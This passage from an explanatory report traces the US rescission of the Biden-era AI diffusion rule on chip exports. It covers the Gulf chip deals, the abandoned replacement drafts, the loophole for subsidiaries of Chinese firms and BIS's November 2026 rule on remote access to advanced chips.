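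The question was still open in March, when Hawkins and Leonard reported that the options included requiring licences without sorting countries into tiers, and that staff were not considering a wholesale repeal. Dropping the tiers would have removed the insult to Poland and Israel and given officials something to trade in separate talks with each government. But the Carnegie Endowment doubted that the State and Commerce departments had enough people to negotiate dozens of such deals. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and had never reached a broader agreement with the UAE.

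On 7 May, eight days before the compliance deadline, Hawkins and fellow Bloomberg reporter Stephanie Lai reported in *Trump to rescind global chip curbs, prep new AI restrictions* that the administration would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Their sources said officials were drafting a replacement, likely to rely on direct negotiations with countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and intended to restrict Malaysia and Thailand over diversion to China. The sources also said existing chip controls would stay in force. Officials had not decided what to do about model weights.

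Lai and Hawkins again cited unnamed people on the plan, but this time they also had an on-the-record statement from BIS, which called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Nvidia's shares rose 3.1% and a benchmark index of chip shares rose 1.7%. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* credited Bloomberg with the first report and added a source of its own.

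The announcement came on Tuesday, 13 May, as Trump began a trip to the Gulf. Lai and Hawkins had reported that it could come as early as the previous Thursday. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Despite the title, BIS had not yet removed the rule from the regulations. It said it would publish a regulation to do that and issue a replacement later.

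BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. In the first, it warned that Chinese companies had probably made certain advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, in violation of US export controls, and that anyone using them could be breaking the law too. Steptoe, a law firm, pointed out that this applied to companies anywhere in the world. In the second, BIS warned against letting Chinese companies train AI models on American chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and in the third it listed signs of diversion. The administration thus removed the caps and also threatened Huawei's customers, although the industry's argument about Huawei could have allowed it to leave the matter to competition.

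### Known reasons and likely ones

BIS said in its announcement that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". These were the lobbyists' arguments, in places almost word for word. Smith had complained in February of an "overly complex" rule that put friends in "a second tier". Officials evidently found the arguments useful in public, but the resemblance doesn't show that lobbying changed anyone's mind. An administration already reversing many of Biden's policies may not have needed much persuading.

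BIS dropped the whole rule, as Nvidia and Oracle wanted, including the security conditions that Microsoft had asked it to keep.

Bargaining is another likely motive. Lai and Hawkins reported that the UAE had been pushing for a chip agreement, and that its pledge to invest up to $1.4 trillion in the United States had "bent the conversation" in its favour. This is their story's most direct claim about influence, but it concerns the UAE's own access to chips rather than the decision to repeal a global rule. The date proves little either, because officials had to act by 15 May whether or not Trump was visiting the Gulf.

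Polish politicians competed for credit for the repeal. The deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, pointed to months of government advocacy, while Karol Nawrocki, an opposition-backed candidate in that month's presidential election, said he had urged senior White House officials to reverse the rule. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) backed Nawrocki and quoted a National Security Council spokesman, who confirmed that Nawrocki had "conveyed the urgent need" for repeal. The Washington correspondent of Polskie Radio dismissed the idea that Nawrocki's meeting with Trump had influenced the decision, and cited an April Reuters report that Trump saw chip policy as a bargaining tool in trade talks. The spokesman confirmed only that Nawrocki had asked for repeal, as many others had.

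If staff were not considering a wholesale repeal in late March, the plan changed within about six weeks. Neither BIS nor Lai and Hawkins said who pushed for the change or when Trump approved it.

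## What was to replace the rule, and when was it formally removed?

From May 2025 to November 2026, BIS did not enforce the AI diffusion rule, but the rule stayed on the books. An agency can stop enforcing a regulation without publishing a new one, but it has to publish a new one to remove it. In the meantime, exporters had a press release that contradicted the published regulation. The law firm Pillsbury observed that this left companies to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

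BIS's plans were also less clear than its announcement suggested. In the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), BIS said it would rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework. BIS took 18 months to publish anything and abandoned at least two drafts in that time.

### The Gulf chip deals

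While officials worked on a general rule, the administration negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time. BIS still required licences for sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia after the administration dropped the diffusion rule, as it had since 2023. Each deal was therefore in effect a promise to grant licences.

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering letting the UAE buy more than a million advanced Nvidia chips, at 500,000 a year until 2027. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. G42's share alone, about 200,000 chips, would have been four times the old country cap, even if each chip were no more powerful than an H100. A million such chips would have been 20 times the cap, but that comparison overstates the change because American companies with universal VEU status could have built in the UAE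 outside the cap.

Nvidia announced a smaller sale to Saudi Arabia during Trump's visit that month. It would supply 18,000 GB300s, from its newer Blackwell generation, to Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

By late July the UAE plan had stalled because officials feared that China could get access to the chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. Those two approvals had taken six months, which supports the Carnegie Endowment's doubt that the government had enough staff to negotiate dozens of such deals. The department eased export controls for the UAE further in July 2026, according to BIS.

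### The July 2025 draft on Malaysia and Thailand

On 4 July 2025 Hawkins reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025), the aim was to stop China from getting Nvidia processors through intermediaries in those countries. The draft would also have formally rescinded the diffusion rule.

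The draft would have dropped the worldwide licence requirement and added new ones only where officials suspected smuggling. It was much narrower than the "global" replacement BIS had promised, and it set no security standards for large data centres in countries such as India. But it would have settled which regulations were in force. Hawkins's sources warned that the draft was not final, and the department never issued it.

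The Malaysia and Thailand draft most likely stalled because of trade talks with China. At the end of July, two industry sources told Semafor that the administration was debating whether to replace the diffusion rule at all. Semafor noted that having no new rule would give Trump more flexibility in the talks, which were a priority for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The administration had also just approved sales to China of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip, after blocking them in the spring. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security thought that "the tech side has the upper hand" for the moment. None of this is proof, but new curbs aimed at Chinese smuggling would have been awkward while Washington was offering Beijing concessions on chips.

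### The March 2026 draft on worldwide permits

On 26 February 2026, BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. On 5 March, Hawkins reported that the Commerce Department's next draft would instead require US permission to ship AI chips anywhere in the world. Bloomberg Government described it as covering "virtually all exports" of AI chips.

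The conditions depended on the size of the purchase:

- up to 1,000 GB300s, a simple review;
- larger clusters, clearance in advance;
- more than 200,000 GB300s, promises from the buyer's government and investment in the United States.

The planned replacement had no tiers, so British and Indian buyers alike would have needed a permit. It also had no cap, so a country that satisfied the US government could in principle have imported any number of chips. But the smallest buyers would have been worse off. A university that wanted 200 processors needed no licence under the Biden rule, but would have had to go through a review under the replacement.

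The investment condition was also new. The Biden administration had asked foreign governments for security assurances in return for a higher cap, but not for money. Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw a document on the plan, however, wrote that officials were considering requiring investment in American data centres *or* security guarantees for 200,000 chips or more. The difference matters to a country that could offer only one. A rich Gulf state could easily invest, but a poorer ally might find it much easier to promise good security.

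The White House opposed the draft almost at once, and on the day of Hawkins's story the Commerce Department posted on X that any new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. People familiar with the draft told Freifeld that it also seemed quite burdensome.

The department withdrew the rule on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that a Trump administration official played the episode down, saying discussions of the draft had been preliminary. But BIS had submitted the draft for formal review as a final rule, which agencies don't normally do with a preliminary idea.

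### Had Chinese firms been able to buy Blackwell chips legally?

Eleven weeks later, officials discovered that they disagreed about what the existing rules were. The dispute concerned foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, such as a data-centre business in Malaysia owned by a parent in Hangzhou.

In 2023 BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. The diffusion rule absorbed this into a broader requirement covering every customer in every country. When BIS stopped enforcing the broader requirement in May 2025, it didn't say whether the older one still applied outside the 45 or so countries already under chip controls. If the older one no longer applied there, a company could sell Nvidia's best processors without a licence to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, though not to Alibaba in China.

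An anonymous memo making this argument, "The floodgates have quietly opened", circulated in Washington from Friday 29 May 2026. That Sunday, BIS issued guidance stating that the licence requirement was in effect. The guidance covered companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever their subsidiaries operated, according to a law firm's summary, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

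Hawkins gave the fullest account of the argument on 5 June, in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*. An unnamed BIS official told Hawkins that the loophole had never existed and that anyone who had shipped chips to Chinese firms without a licence had broken the law. Some other Trump officials and export control specialists believed such shipments had been legal until the Sunday notice. Hawkins pointed out that BIS's position implied the bureau had been enforcing one part of the diffusion rule all along, even after announcing that it would not enforce the rule.

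Some companies had behaved as though the requirement was still in force, for example by applying for licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. But the memo's anonymous writers alleged that BIS had sent a company a written opinion in spring 2026 confirming that no licence was needed. They gave no evidence, and the BIS official said the allegation was false. Asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

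Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote on social media that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwell chips through the loophole, "very likely at scale", Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters. One chip industry source told them that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported. Hawkins, however, wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened. One unnamed source is thin support for so large a number, and neither story identified a shipment.

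Nvidia replied that the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter requiring licences for these sales. But Nvidia's processors usually reach customers inside servers that other companies assemble, and the letter did not bind those companies. An Nvidia official acknowledged this legal interpretation to Hawkins on condition of anonymity. On the record, a spokesperson dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said the company's partners had always operated as though it did not exist.

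The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. It also did not deal with foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A separate rule of January 2025 required foundries such as TSMC to check that the advanced chips they made were not for Chinese front companies. In 2024, TSMC had turned out to have made millions of processors for a company that passed them to Huawei. Saif Khan, who had worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that the foundry rule depended legally on the diffusion rule, so dropping one had arguably nullified the other. BIS denied this too.

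Hawkins noted that BIS had twice drafted rules that would have made both questions obsolete by putting a clear licence requirement back into the regulations. The administration had treated choosing a replacement as something it could put off, and as a result its own officials spent a year unable to agree on whether a central restriction on China was law.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS removed most of the diffusion rule through an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public comments on it. The bureau released the text on 16 November and published it in the Federal Register on 19 November as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. BIS usually writes chip regulations itself, but its announcement credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing this one (BIS, 2026).

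Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes, and Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists the deleted provisions.

| Part of the diffusion rule | What BIS did with it |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for AI chips worldwide | Replaced with requirements for particular countries and uses |
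| Country tiers and caps | Removed |
| Exemption for small orders | Removed |
| Data-centre VEU scheme | Removed |
| Controls on model weights | Removed |
| Licence exception for chip manufacturing | Kept |
| Worldwide reach over foreign-made chips | Kept |

Gayed wrote that BIS had rescinded the entire rule, but the provisions in the last two rows remained in force. The manufacturing exception lets companies move chips between countries for production without a licence for each step. The last provision applies American export rules to chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are sent. Without it, the new restrictions would not have covered many of the chips they were meant to control, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan.

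The diffusion rule, which contained the first US export controls on model weights, was removed. The notice states that BIS never enforced it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). That statement is hard to reconcile with what Hawkins understood BIS to be claiming in June.

#### Five new countries

BIS restored the licence requirements for China, most of the Middle East and the other countries covered by the 2023 controls. It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Malaysia and Thailand had been in the July 2025 draft. Brazil's inclusion fits the Carnegie Endowment's prediction that controls on Southeast Asia might push smuggling towards Latin America.

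US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports the transactions. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this provision, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The diffusion rule had also favoured American cloud companies, through universal VEU status, but it had limited the share of their computing power they could put abroad. The new rule has no such limits. Oracle, whose Malaysian project would probably have exceeded the 7% limit, got most of what it had lobbied for.

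Buyers in most other countries, including Poland and India, no longer face a general licence requirement or a national limit. They still have to consider the rule's other main provision, which applies worldwide.

#### The limit on renting to Chinese firms

Chinese companies had long been able to rent computing power that they could not import. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

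BIS got around its own precedent by regulating the chips instead of the rental. A company now needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will be used in a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit is about 760 chips. That is less than half of what the diffusion rule let a single small buyer import each year without a licence.

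The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres. If an operator gave Chinese customers access to 400 H100s at each of two sites that shared their workloads, the total would be 12.7 million TPP and the control would apply, although neither site alone would reach the limit. The control also covers later changes of use, so an operator could not buy chips for local banks and then turn them over to a Chinese AI company. Morrison Foerster singled out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as issues for companies to raise in their comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

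Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because the threat concerns future chip shipments, it is a strong incentive for operators that plan to expand but a weaker one for those that have all the chips they need. Morrison Foerster considered BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements of this kind open to dispute.

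The rule also makes it harder for foundries to treat an advanced chip as exempt from the data-centre controls when its designer is not on an approved list. What a foundry must show depends on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. In June, BIS had denied that the checks this rule tightens were in doubt.

#### Reactions and later changes

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Gayed called it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. Both descriptions are fair, since the administration gave up control over sales to most of the world but tightened control over Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

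Bloomberg covered the rule on 16 November and linked it to scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that report without naming a reporter, so it is unclear whether Hawkins wrote it.

BIS's home page showed no amendment to the rule on 5 December, but Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had told CNN on 29 November that the government would tighten controls if it found that chips had reached China. He also said that sales of next-generation chips would face stricter procedures, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).
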